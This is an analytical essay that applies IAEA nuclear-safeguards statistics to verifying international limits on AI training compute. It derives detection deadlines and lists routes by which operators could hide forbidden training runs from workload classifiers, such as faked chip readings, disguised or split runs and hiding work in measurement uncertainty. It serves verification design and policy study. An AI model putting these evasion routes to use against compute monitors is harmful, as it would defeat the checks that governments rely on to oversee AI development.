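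Checking containers one at a time is a poor way to find small losses. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* examines an additional test that inspectors could use, which adds up the differences between declared and measured amounts across all the sampled items in a group. This test detects bias defects better than separate tests do, because random errors tend to cancel out in the sum while shortages accumulate.

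### Losses hidden in measurement error

Operators of plants that process powders and liquids calculate a material balance, because they cannot rely on counting containers when the material keeps moving and changing form. They add what the plant received to the opening stock, then subtract what it shipped and what is left at the end. The result, called material unaccounted for, is rarely exactly zero because of measurement errors.

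A state can hide a protracted diversion without falsifying any records if it removes so little material at a time that the shortages in its accounts could be explained by these errors.

Inspectors estimate the standard error of the balance by combining the uncertainties of all the measurements in it. They then set a threshold above which they treat a shortage as significant. The IAEA generally sets a low false alarm probability, such as 1 per cent, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. If errors follow a bell curve and inspectors test only for losses, a 1 per cent probability puts the threshold at 2.33 standard errors.

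With a standard error of 3 kg, the threshold is about 7 kg. A true loss of 8 kg will usually produce a shortage above this, but measurement errors will sometimes bring the figure below it, so inspectors detect the loss about 63 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 8 kg, the threshold rises to 18.6 kg, and inspectors detect the same loss only about 9 per cent of the time. They could lower the threshold, but only by accepting more false alarms:

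| Standard error of the balance | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss with 1 per cent false alarms | Chance with 5 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 63 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 8 kg | 9 per cent | 26 per cent |

To detect the loss 90 per cent of the time with 1 per cent false alarms, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.2 kg. This is hard at a large plant because the errors grow with the amount of material it handles while the significant quantity stays the same.

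Reardon, Mullen and Harms showed this in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (1981) for plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Their work at Pacific Northwest Laboratory in the United States was part of a technical support programme for the IAEA. They modelled plants that process 200, 400 and 600 tonnes of uranium a year, with standard errors of about 0.3 per cent of throughput. They set a significant quantity at 2,500 kg of uranium and the target detection probability at 95 per cent, with 5 per cent false alarms.

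The calculation above, applied to their figures, gives a detection probability of about 99 per cent at the smallest plant, 68 per cent at the middle one and 40 per cent at the largest. It assumes that the operator has not falsified its records and that inspectors add no errors of their own. When Reardon and colleagues also included the inspectors' errors, they found that detection through the material balance tended to miss the 95 per cent goal unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good.

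The results were better for gross defects, which inspectors could detect as planned if they had enough staff. Smaller defects were harder to detect, and how hard depended on where in the plant they occurred. Before the operator loaded the fuel pellets into rods, inspectors could still detect these defects by random sampling, though perhaps less often than planned. After loading, they probably could not detect them without other measures, such as surveillance. The same route could therefore be easy or hard to detect, depending on the step at which the state took the material.

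The problem is more serious at reprocessing plants, because they separate plutonium. Cochran puts their accounting discrepancies at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material they process. A pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 800 kg of plutonium, so the discrepancy could reach 4 to 8 kg. He concludes that a state could divert a significant quantity from such a plant over a year without detection, or from a commercial plant ten times larger in about a month. This is only a rough guide, because the size of a typical discrepancy does not by itself determine how often inspectors would detect an extra loss. If the standard error were 4 kg, the test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still detect an 8 kg loss 37 per cent of the time.

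The IAEA checks the balance for each period and tracks the cumulative total over successive periods, where a repeated small loss should show up as a trend. Inspectors also make their own measurements, which can reveal that a container holds less than recorded.

Detecting a significant shortage helps only if someone acts on it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes the response to such discrepancies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe as "anything but timely".

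### Planned and achieved probabilities

The IAEA notes that an inspection planned for 90 per cent detection may achieve a lower probability, because detection depends partly on how well the instruments identify defects. The sample-size formula accounts only for the selection of items, and it assumes that every container holds the same amount of material.

Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, investigated what happens when containers hold different amounts and a state empties as few as possible. Suppose the average in the store of 200 containers is still 2 kg, but a few containers hold 4 kg. The state can then obtain 8 kg from two containers instead of four. If inspectors check the planned 88, they have only about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of those two.

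*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation (2021)* tests other simplifications by simulating many inspections, using typical IAEA inspection data and diversions of up to two significant quantities. One simplification is that a state takes the same amount from every container it diverts material from. When the researchers dropped this assumption, the effectiveness of measurements for partial defects became considerably more complicated.

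They also questioned whether instrument errors follow a bell curve. They used a handheld radiation detector to measure the enrichment of reactor fuel elements while removing the fuel plates. They then fitted other curves to the detector's actual performance, used these in the simulation, and compared the results with those from the usual model. The comparison showed that field data on how an instrument responds to a partly emptied item can replace the assumed bell curve.

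A state can also combine sources. Inspectors normally sort material into groups of similar items, called strata, and plan a sample for each group as if the whole significant quantity would come from it. Bevill and colleagues calculated what happens when a state spreads the diversion over several strata. If DP₁, DP₂ and so on are the detection probabilities for the amounts taken from each stratum, the overall probability is:

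1 − (1 − DP₁)(1 − DP₂)(1 − DP₃)…

The state chooses how much to take from each stratum so that the overall detection probability is as small as possible. The paper's example uses invented but realistic figures for an enrichment plant that stores depleted, natural and enriched uranium. The lowest detection probability for any single stratum was 13.2 per cent, for natural uranium. But the state reduced the overall probability to 11.2 per cent by taking about 80 per cent of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium, the rest from the depleted uranium and none from the natural uranium.

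With this split, the state takes enriched uranium containing 59.8 kg of uranium-235, just under the 60 kg in one cylinder. It can get this by nearly emptying a single cylinder, and inspectors who check 44 of the 500 cylinders have an 8.8 per cent chance of picking that one. To take more than 60 kg, the state would have to take some from a second cylinder.

In a second example with four strata of plutonium, every stratum had a detection probability of at least 90.8 per cent, but combining the strata lowered it to 84.6 per cent. The method can overestimate the lowest detection probability but can't underestimate it, so the true figure may be lower. An operator who split a forbidden training run among several disguises could reduce the chance of detection in the same way, even if a classifier had passed a separate test on each disguise.

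Outsiders have little way of knowing how often inspectors reach their goals. FDD, a Washington think tank, reported in 2017 that IAEA guidelines still required facilities and states to meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that the agency's annual implementation report no longer included the results. In 2010, the agency had also stopped reporting its performance in verifying direct-use material.

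### Targets for undeclared activities

These calculations need a list of declared items to sample from, and a secret plant does not appear on it. Inspectors therefore have to search for signs that an activity has taken place. The IAEA can still define a selection probability for this search, which depends on how often inspectors do work that could find the evidence and on how long the evidence lasts. The identification probability is the chance that they recognise evidence that is still there.

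Suppose a state misuses a declared facility and the evidence remains for 73 days. One visit on a random day of the year has a 20 per cent chance of falling in that period. If inspectors recognise the evidence half the time, the detection probability is 10 per cent. They can raise it by visiting more often or by using a method that finds older traces.

Analysts looking for an undeclared facility may not know where to look, how long the evidence lasts or how likely they are to recognise it. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, says that IAEA presentations suggest a different kind of target for this work. These targets would specify how often staff carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, field activities, such as visits under the wider access rights that some states have granted. Arno uses case studies of several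 fictional states to show how analysts could set priorities for this work.

A frequency is easy to check, but it measures effort rather than how likely the work is to find a secret plant. In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* (2019), Goodman, Adams and Lockwood, who all worked for the United States government, argue that targets must use real measures of effectiveness. They want the IAEA to be able to use the targets to plan its inspections and afterwards judge whether it met them. They also think well-defined targets would ease states' worries about discrimination.

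Their argument is right about what a target should measure, but nobody has a sound way to calculate the probability of detecting a secret plant. A made-up figure would be worse than a schedule of work, because readers would take it for a measurement. Inspectors can reasonably use probabilities for declared material and frequencies for the search for secret plants, as long as nobody adds the two together or treats a completed schedule as proof that a state has no secret plant.

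### Criticism of the amounts and deadlines

Cochran argues that the significant quantities for direct-use material are about eight times too high. He cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a state with low technical capability would need 3 kg of plutonium to build a one-kiloton weapon, while a state with high capability would need 1 kg. For a 20-kiloton weapon, close to the size of the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, the estimates range from 3 to 6 kg.

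He also finds the amounts inconsistent with each other. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent falls on the boundary between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium. A state that took 375 kg of it would have 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity on the low-enriched scale. Enriching it further would give the state about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities on the high-enriched scale.

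He objects to the deadlines because the one-month goal is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of how quickly a state could finish the components. He considers the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal realistic, because in July 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory apparently needed nine days or less to make the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks three weeks is too long for plutonium compounds, since a small laboratory could turn them into metal in a few days. He would also replace the estimate of one to three months for irradiated fuel with the much shorter one for separated material where a state already has a reprocessing plant, because the state could divert plutonium from the plant.

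The IAEA replies that the amounts include manufacturing losses and are not critical masses. They began as guidelines for planning inspections, and a state that takes less than a significant quantity can still be detected. If inspectors check 88 of the 200 containers in the earlier example, a state that empties just one has a 44 per cent chance of being caught. But the IAEA defines a significant quantity as an amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. If the estimates Cochran cites are even roughly right, 8 kg is too high for plutonium by that definition.

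On the deadlines, the agency can point out that the conversion times assume a state has everything else ready, which few states do. The agency's glossary used to define detection time as the longest acceptable delay before inspectors notice a diversion. The current edition defines it as the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, for example from the diversion until the end of the path. This allows a longer deadline when a state would have to build a plant first, but not when it already holds plutonium metal and has prepared everything else.

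Stricter numbers would also require more inspection and more precise measurement. If the significant quantity for plutonium fell to 1 kg, a state would need to take from only one of the 200 containers, and inspectors would have to check 180 instead of 88 for a 90 per cent chance of detection. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the standard error would have to fall from 2.2 kg to less than 0.3 kg. The agency's agreements require it to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Cochran himself notes that limited resources and resistance from member states already keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

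More frequent inspections would not fully solve the problem of time either. Cochran argues that even one month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. In that time, IAEA staff would have to write a report for the agency's governing board, and the board would have to take the case to the United Nations Security Council. Governments could therefore act too late even if inspectors met the deadline for separated plutonium and high-enriched uranium.

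Larrimore, who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, also proposed in 2009 changing the timeliness goal for low-enriched uranium in some states and redefining certain categories of material. He has since written that the IAEA could still take up these suggestions.

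## Choosing the amount and the deadline for covert training

Anyone designing a test for a workload classifier must first know how much hidden training inspectors need to be able to detect, and how soon. Daley raises both questions, and also asks how to count a run spread over several sites and when better training methods will make an agreed limit obsolete. He warns that if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the operator has trained and copied the model, governments will learn about the run without getting any warning.

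For nuclear material, the IAEA sets the amount with significant quantities and the deadline with timeliness goals. Proposed AI agreements contain figures that could serve as the amount for covert training, but the deadlines calculated below are a new proposal.

### Limits that could serve as the amount

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which limit training compute. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit, a ban above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the ban at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, set it at 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25 FLOP.

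Two more recent proposals define the limit differently. Daley gives the example of an agreement to declare all runs above some unspecified quantity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause development once AI reaches the level of top human experts. A limit on ability is closer to what governments worry about, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so they use computation as a substitute.

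The limit is 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. To leave a safety margin, it is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

A limit of this kind also differs from a significant quantity in that a state may not divert any declared nuclear material, however little, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues permits small training runs. An operator could break the draft's rules either by hiding a reportable run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP or by training with more than 10^24 FLOP.

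The larger figure is the better choice for the main test. Scher and colleagues say models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and 10,000 modern chips can finish such a run in under an hour. Testers could still include these smaller runs but require a lower detection probability for them, much as the IAEA does for less sensitive material.

Even 10^24 FLOP is a demanding target. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. At a realistic training speed, 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would perform about 4×10^24 FLOP in two months. A system that could only just detect training at that scale could miss a run that broke the stricter limit of 10^24.

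### How long a forbidden run takes

Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format. A realistic speed is about 40 per cent of that, or 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 28,900 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day.

| Training compute | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
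| 10^22 FLOP | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

Scher and colleagues say a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week. That is true at peak speed, but at 40 per cent utilisation it would take 18 days. An operator could go faster than the table suggests by using newer chips or a less precise number format.

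For the 10^24 limit, running 10,000 chips for three days corresponds to the IAEA's abrupt diversion, and running 100 chips for 289 days corresponds to protracted diversion. A tester should include both, and the 1,000-chip case between them, because a classifier that detects a whole site switching to training may miss a switch by only 1 per cent of it.

The chip count has to include all the chips the operator controls. If ten sites each devote 100 chips to the same run, one site alone would take 289 days to reach the limit, but together they reach it in 29. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may let many small data centres work together in this way.

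A state that prefers a slow run might also avoid monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most undisguised sites with about 10,000 H100s, but that 100 of them would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Finding such a container would require other measures.

An agreement can give inspectors more time by capping the speed of chip clusters. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run needs more than three years to reach the proposal's limit of 10^27 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such cap for monitored sites, so the size of the largest site determines the shortest deadline.

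### When the model becomes usable

The IAEA's deadlines depend on the conversion time of the diverted material. The equivalent for AI is the time from the start of a covert training run until someone can use or copy the model.

Nearly all of this time is the training itself. Once the run ends, the operator can immediately run inference with the model on the same chips, which will look like permitted inference. Copying the model elsewhere takes little longer. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, which a 25-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about five minutes. A slower connection would delay copying but would not stop the operator from using the model on site.

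The deadline therefore has to fall before the run ends, preferably well before. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an operator whose run is 90 per cent complete already has a mostly trained model. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s to operate outside monitored sites. If the operator smuggled out the unfinished model, 16 of these chips could complete the last tenth of the training in about six months, compared with two and a half years if inspectors had stopped the run halfway.

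Halfway is a reasonable working rule, although no calculation shows that it is the right one. If C is the forbidden amount of computation, N the number of chips and s the useful speed of each chip, the run takes C/(N × s). If inspectors need a time R to confirm an alarm and stop the run, then:

latest time for the alarm = C/(2 × N × s) − R

For 10^24 FLOP, this gives the following deadlines, counted from the start of the run:

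| Chips used | Halfway point | Alarm deadline if the response takes a day | Alarm deadline if the response takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 11 hours | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 14 days | 13 days | 7 days |
| 100 | 145 days | 144 days | 138 days |

For the largest site, response time matters as much as the classifier. If inspectors have to get permission and travel, the training run may be over before they arrive. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which could cut the response time to hours if the inspectors also had authority to shut off the power.

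Detection within about a day may be technically possible. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 87 per cent of the best-hidden runs from a day of simulated power readings, with a false alarm probability of 0.1 per cent per run. In the 10,000-chip case, a full day of observation would leave inspectors about 11 hours to stop the run.

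### A longer deadline for rival governments

An alarm can be useful even if nobody stops the run, because a government that learns of it can resume its own AI development. In Gan's economic model of this response, two countries pause, but the one that is behind secretly carries on. The leading country keeps its lead only if the total time it takes to detect the cheating and restart its own programme is shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up.

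In Gan's example, a country that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A cheater who starts a year into the pause therefore needs only 8.6 months, and one who starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

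These figures depend on assumptions that Gan chose for illustration, but a growing stock of chips shortens the deadline regardless of those assumptions, even if nobody changes the limit. In the formula for a single run, doubling the number of chips, N, halves the time to the halfway point.

Whether inspectors have days or months to detect covert training depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is losing a race, governments can still use a warning that arrives after the run ends. Scher and colleagues fear the model itself and think nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligent one even once, so a classifier for their agreement should detect covert training within days. They also note that if a dangerous model already exists, governments must control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks.

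### Different deadlines for different kinds of training

The IAEA allows less time to detect the diversion of plutonium than of natural uranium because plutonium needs less work to become a weapon. Similarly, an existing AI model needs less training to become a forbidden one than a model with untrained weights does. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large collection of data. They can then fine-tune it on a smaller collection, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training favours those that score well.

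Scher and colleagues count all three as training. They set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. Those models can't be recalled, so the stricter limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

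A tenth of the computation takes a tenth of the time. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the halfway point in three and a half hours, one with 1,000 chips in a day and a half, and one with 100 chips in two weeks. Sixteen H100s could complete the whole run in about six months. The draft allows that many chips outside monitored sites, so a state could break this limit without using any chip that a classifier monitors.

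The halfway rule is also less suitable for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A half-pretrained model may be of little use, but an operator who starts from a good model can use every improved copy along the way. This is a reason to set the deadline earlier than halfway, though there is no obvious point to choose.

There is less reason for the deadlines for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to differ, since both start from a usable model and fall under the same limit. They still need separate test results. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing answers, which is inference, so a classifier may recognise one kind of training and miss the other. An agreement would also have to specify whether producing those answers counts towards the limit. If it did not, the run would take longer than the figures given here.

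### An amount that shrinks

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on the builder's skill, varying by a factor of three in the estimates Cochran cites for a small weapon. The computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability also depends on the developer's skill. According to Scher and colleagues, it has historically fallen about threefold a year as training methods have improved.

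If that trend continued for a year, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 3.3×10^23. A covert run on 1,000 chips would last ten days instead of 29. After two years, it would last three days. After a little over four years, the same model would take 10^22 FLOP, which anyone could use without permission.

The safety margin in the draft may already be gone. At this rate of progress, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match one of about 4×10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

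Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes training more efficient. Such a ban might slow the trend, but progress sometimes comes in large steps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Testers should therefore agree on the formula for the deadline as well as the current figure, so they can recalculate the deadline when the limit or the number of chips changes. They should also test the classifier on training runs too short to reach the current limit, to find out whether it would still work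 after a change.

### How long the evidence lasts

If a state takes plutonium from a container, the plutonium is still missing a year later, so inspectors who overlook the loss once can find it at the next stocktaking. Training a forbidden model leaves the chips unchanged. Inspectors might later find the model in a hidden file or hear about it from staff, but a classifier can use only the readings recorded during the training.

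Suppose a site keeps its readings for 30 days and inspectors examine them once a year, on a random date. The inspectors have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing any part of a three-day run. They are much more likely to see part of a 289-day run, but only about a tenth of it, which may not be enough to show that the operator crossed the limit. Inspectors need readings for the whole length of a protracted run to add it up, and they need to analyse readings as they arrive to detect an abrupt run in time.

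Some classifiers need far more storage than others. Rahman and Tajdari's takes nine readings a second, or about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year at four bytes per reading. Gargiulo and Kulp's current sensor takes ten million samples a second. At two bytes per sample, that would produce 1.7 terabytes per chip per day, so a site would have to keep summaries or discard the data quickly.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Daley points out that readings collected to check compliance can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data with future analysis tools. Daley therefore wants limits on how long inspectors keep data, but a short limit would help an operator who trains slowly.

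*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a partial solution. The operator keeps the records and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. If inspectors later ask for the records, they can use the code to check whether anyone has altered them. According to the paper, inspected states generally prefer a longer delay before such checks because it eases their security concerns, while inspectors want a shorter one. This method could preserve evidence of a long run, but a check weeks later is no use against a three-day run.

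Inspectors can also use the records to account for computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a data centre register what its chips have done and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would compare the declared work with the total estimated from power meters and other sensors.

Like the IAEA's material balance, this becomes less sensitive at large sites, because a run of a given size is a smaller share of the total. A site with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days in a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP uses only 0.8 per cent of them. To detect a gap that small 90 per cent of the time with 1 per cent false alarms, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.2 per cent of the total. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would need 0.02 per cent. Inspectors who doubt last year's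 figures also cannot measure the computation again, because it leaves no stock behind.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these calculations sets an acceptable failure rate for inspectors. In Gan's model, two sensible answers can be far apart. The model gives a country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for cheating and being caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

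A government could accept a 32 per cent chance of detection because that removes the incentive to cheat. But if the other side cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would take six times as much monitoring in this model. The most monitoring that either country would pay for would give only about a 49 per cent chance of detection at the start of the pause. The model's payoffs are invented, and real governments would disagree about them.

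Daley uses the 1963 test-ban talks to show how such disagreements develop. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which could also have served as cover for spying. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the only category that needed inspections.

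Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes a dispute over whether a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught.

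The deadline for covert training could be disputed in the same way. Someone who wants an agreement to fail can choose a limit of 10^22 FLOP and a site with 10,000 chips, and object that no inspector can respond within the resulting 42 minutes. A supporter can choose 10^25 FLOP and 1,000 chips, which gives inspectors 289 days. Both calculations are correct. Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, so an opponent can always find some remaining risk.

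Daley expects the dispute to escalate. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rivals less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival states then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. He doesn't think technical work can end this cycle, but thinks joint tests could slow it. Governments would run these tests before their negotiating positions hardened, with disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error.

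Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He says AI needs much shorter cycles. If the computation needed for a given model keeps falling threefold a year, an amount proposed at the start of two years of talks would be nine times too large by the end.

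## Listing the ways to pass off training as permitted work

A complete acquisition path gives a state one significant quantity of nuclear material. Under an agreement that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a complete path would give the operator a usable model trained above that limit. The list of routes and the grid of test classes below are new proposals, based on existing accounts of how operators might break AI agreements.

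### The steps of a covert training run

The operator has to obtain chips, train the model, keep it or move it elsewhere, and then use it. As in the IAEA's plutonium example, each step can be declared or undeclared.

| Step | Using declared chips or sites | Using undeclared chips or sites |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | Use chips that inspectors already monitor | Buy, make or divert chips that inspectors do not know about |
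| Run the training | Train on monitored chips while claiming to do permitted work | Train at a hidden site or on hidden chips |
| Keep or move the model | Store it at the site among permitted models | Copy it to hidden storage |
| Use the model | Run it as if it were a permitted model | Run it on hidden chips |

An operator can switch between the columns, for example by training on declared chips and then running the model on hidden ones. A workload classifier covers only the training step, and only on chips that send it readings.

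Inspectors have further chances at the other steps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on AI research, some of which would help here. Inspectors could test an organisation's models for gains in ability that its declared work does not explain, or restrict chips so that they run only approved models. Either measure might reveal a forbidden model after inspectors had missed its training, though the operator would already have the model by then.

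Preparation is much harder to detect. Before training, the operator may need to develop new methods, just as the state in the plutonium example has to make uranium targets. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### Five claims to verify

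Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and reworked it into a set of claims about AI computing. If all the claims are true, no large-scale violation has taken place. Their numbering is useful for sorting the routes:

- **1.A:** Operators really did the work they declared.
- **1.B:** The declared work follows the rules.
- **2.A:** Declared clusters (groups of connected chips) did no other large-scale work.
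- **2.B.1:** Known data centres contain no undeclared clusters.
- **2.B.2:** There are no undeclared clusters anywhere else.

A cheater needs to make only one claim false without being caught, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by the claim with the weakest checks. They note an exception, since an operator could combine several violations that are each too small to count. To address this, they halve the threshold whenever they divide a goal in two.

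With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, this gives a threshold of 2.5×10^23 for each of 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, and 1.25×10^23 for each of the other two. An operator who stayed just below all five thresholds would not reach 10^24 in total. This makes the test harder, because a classifier that checks for undeclared work on declared chips would have to detect a quarter of the original amount, which a thousand H100s could finish in about a week.

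### Seven routes

The routes differ in where inspectors lose the evidence, which determines whether a better classifier would help.

| Route | Claim it makes false | Can a classifier detect it? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | 2.B.2 | No | Chip tracking, satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Unmonitored chips at a declared site | 2.B.1 | Only if it uses readings for the whole site | Chip counts, physical inspection |
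| Monitored chips with false readings | 1.A or 2.A | No | Protected counters, sensors outside the operator's control |
| Monitored chips with true readings but disguised work | 1.A or 2.A | Yes | Re-running declared work |
| Work split among sites or customers | 1.A or 2.A | In part | Combining results, limiting connections between chips |
| Permitted training used as cover | 1.A or 1.B | In part | Re-running declared work, accounting for chip time |
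| Denied access | Any of them | No | Rules that treat refusal as a violation |

**Undeclared sites.** About 80 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. They expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Satellite images would reveal few small sites. One image-recognition program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one.

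**Unmonitored chips at a declared site.** A classifier that reads each chip separately has no data from a chip that is not connected to it. The facility power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would still include that chip's electricity use. But their simulations gave the main training run 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power and treated smaller training runs as normal background. The simulations therefore do not show that the meter would detect a hundred extra chips at a site with 10,000.

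**False readings.** An operator who controls the software that reports a chip's counters could invent readings or replay a recording of permitted work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out that no improvement to the classifier can solve this. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections: counters that the operator's software cannot alter, signatures that prove readings are fresh and come from the right chip, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what inspectors could learn without such protections. Delays in computation and memory access can indicate how heavily someone is using a chip, even if neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

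In **disguised work**, the readings are accurate, but the operator has changed the training to resemble something else. Workload classifiers are meant to solve this problem, and most of their tests should address it.

**Split work.** Rahman and Tajdari distinguish an operator who owns the hardware from a customer who rents it. A customer cannot hide chips or falsify their counters, but could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none sees a reportable amount. Each company's classifier might label its part as training, but the violation would appear only when someone added the parts together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making this harder by giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections within the group but only slow ones to the outside, which could carry text but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

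An operator could declare one forbidden training run as several smaller, unrelated runs that are each permitted. A classifier would correctly label each one as training and still miss the violation. Inspectors would have to re-run parts of the declared work or compare the resulting models to discover it. A classifier can help if the chips train for longer than the operator declared, because it can measure the extra time.

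**Denied access.** Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. It allows short-notice inspections of any facility with no right of refusal, although no member state has ever requested one. For a classifier, missing readings are equivalent to denied access. At a site with 10,000 H100s, inspectors who need a day to respond must raise the alarm within 11 hours, so any longer gap in the readings should itself count as an alarm.

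### IAEA concealment methods and their equivalents

The IAEA's concealment methods offer a second check on the list, because each one shows how an operator might defeat a particular measure.

| IAEA concealment method | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Tampering with seals, cameras or accounting work | Tampering with sensors, counters or the channel that carries their readings |
| Falsifying records | Recording forbidden training as permitted work, or omitting it |
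| Hiding a loss in measurement error | Hiding training in the uncertainty about how much computation took place |
| Hiding a loss in the difference between the sender's and receiver's measurements | A partial one: differences between a customer's record of a job and the data centre's |
| Borrowing material from another facility | Borrowing chips for a hardware count; none for past computation |
| Substituting dummy items | Dummy chips in a hardware count; none for computation |
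| Obstructing access | Refusing entry, withholding readings or disconnecting sensors |

The closest match is hiding a loss in measurement error. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation could take place without raising a site's electricity use above what its declared work might explain. The energy needed for one operation varies, for example with the number format, and a power meter cannot reveal which format the chips used. Inspectors therefore have to allow for the most expensive honest explanation. If the declared work actually used less energy, the difference is available for hidden work:

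hidden work ≤ (declared work × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty in other energy use) / lowest energy per hidden operation

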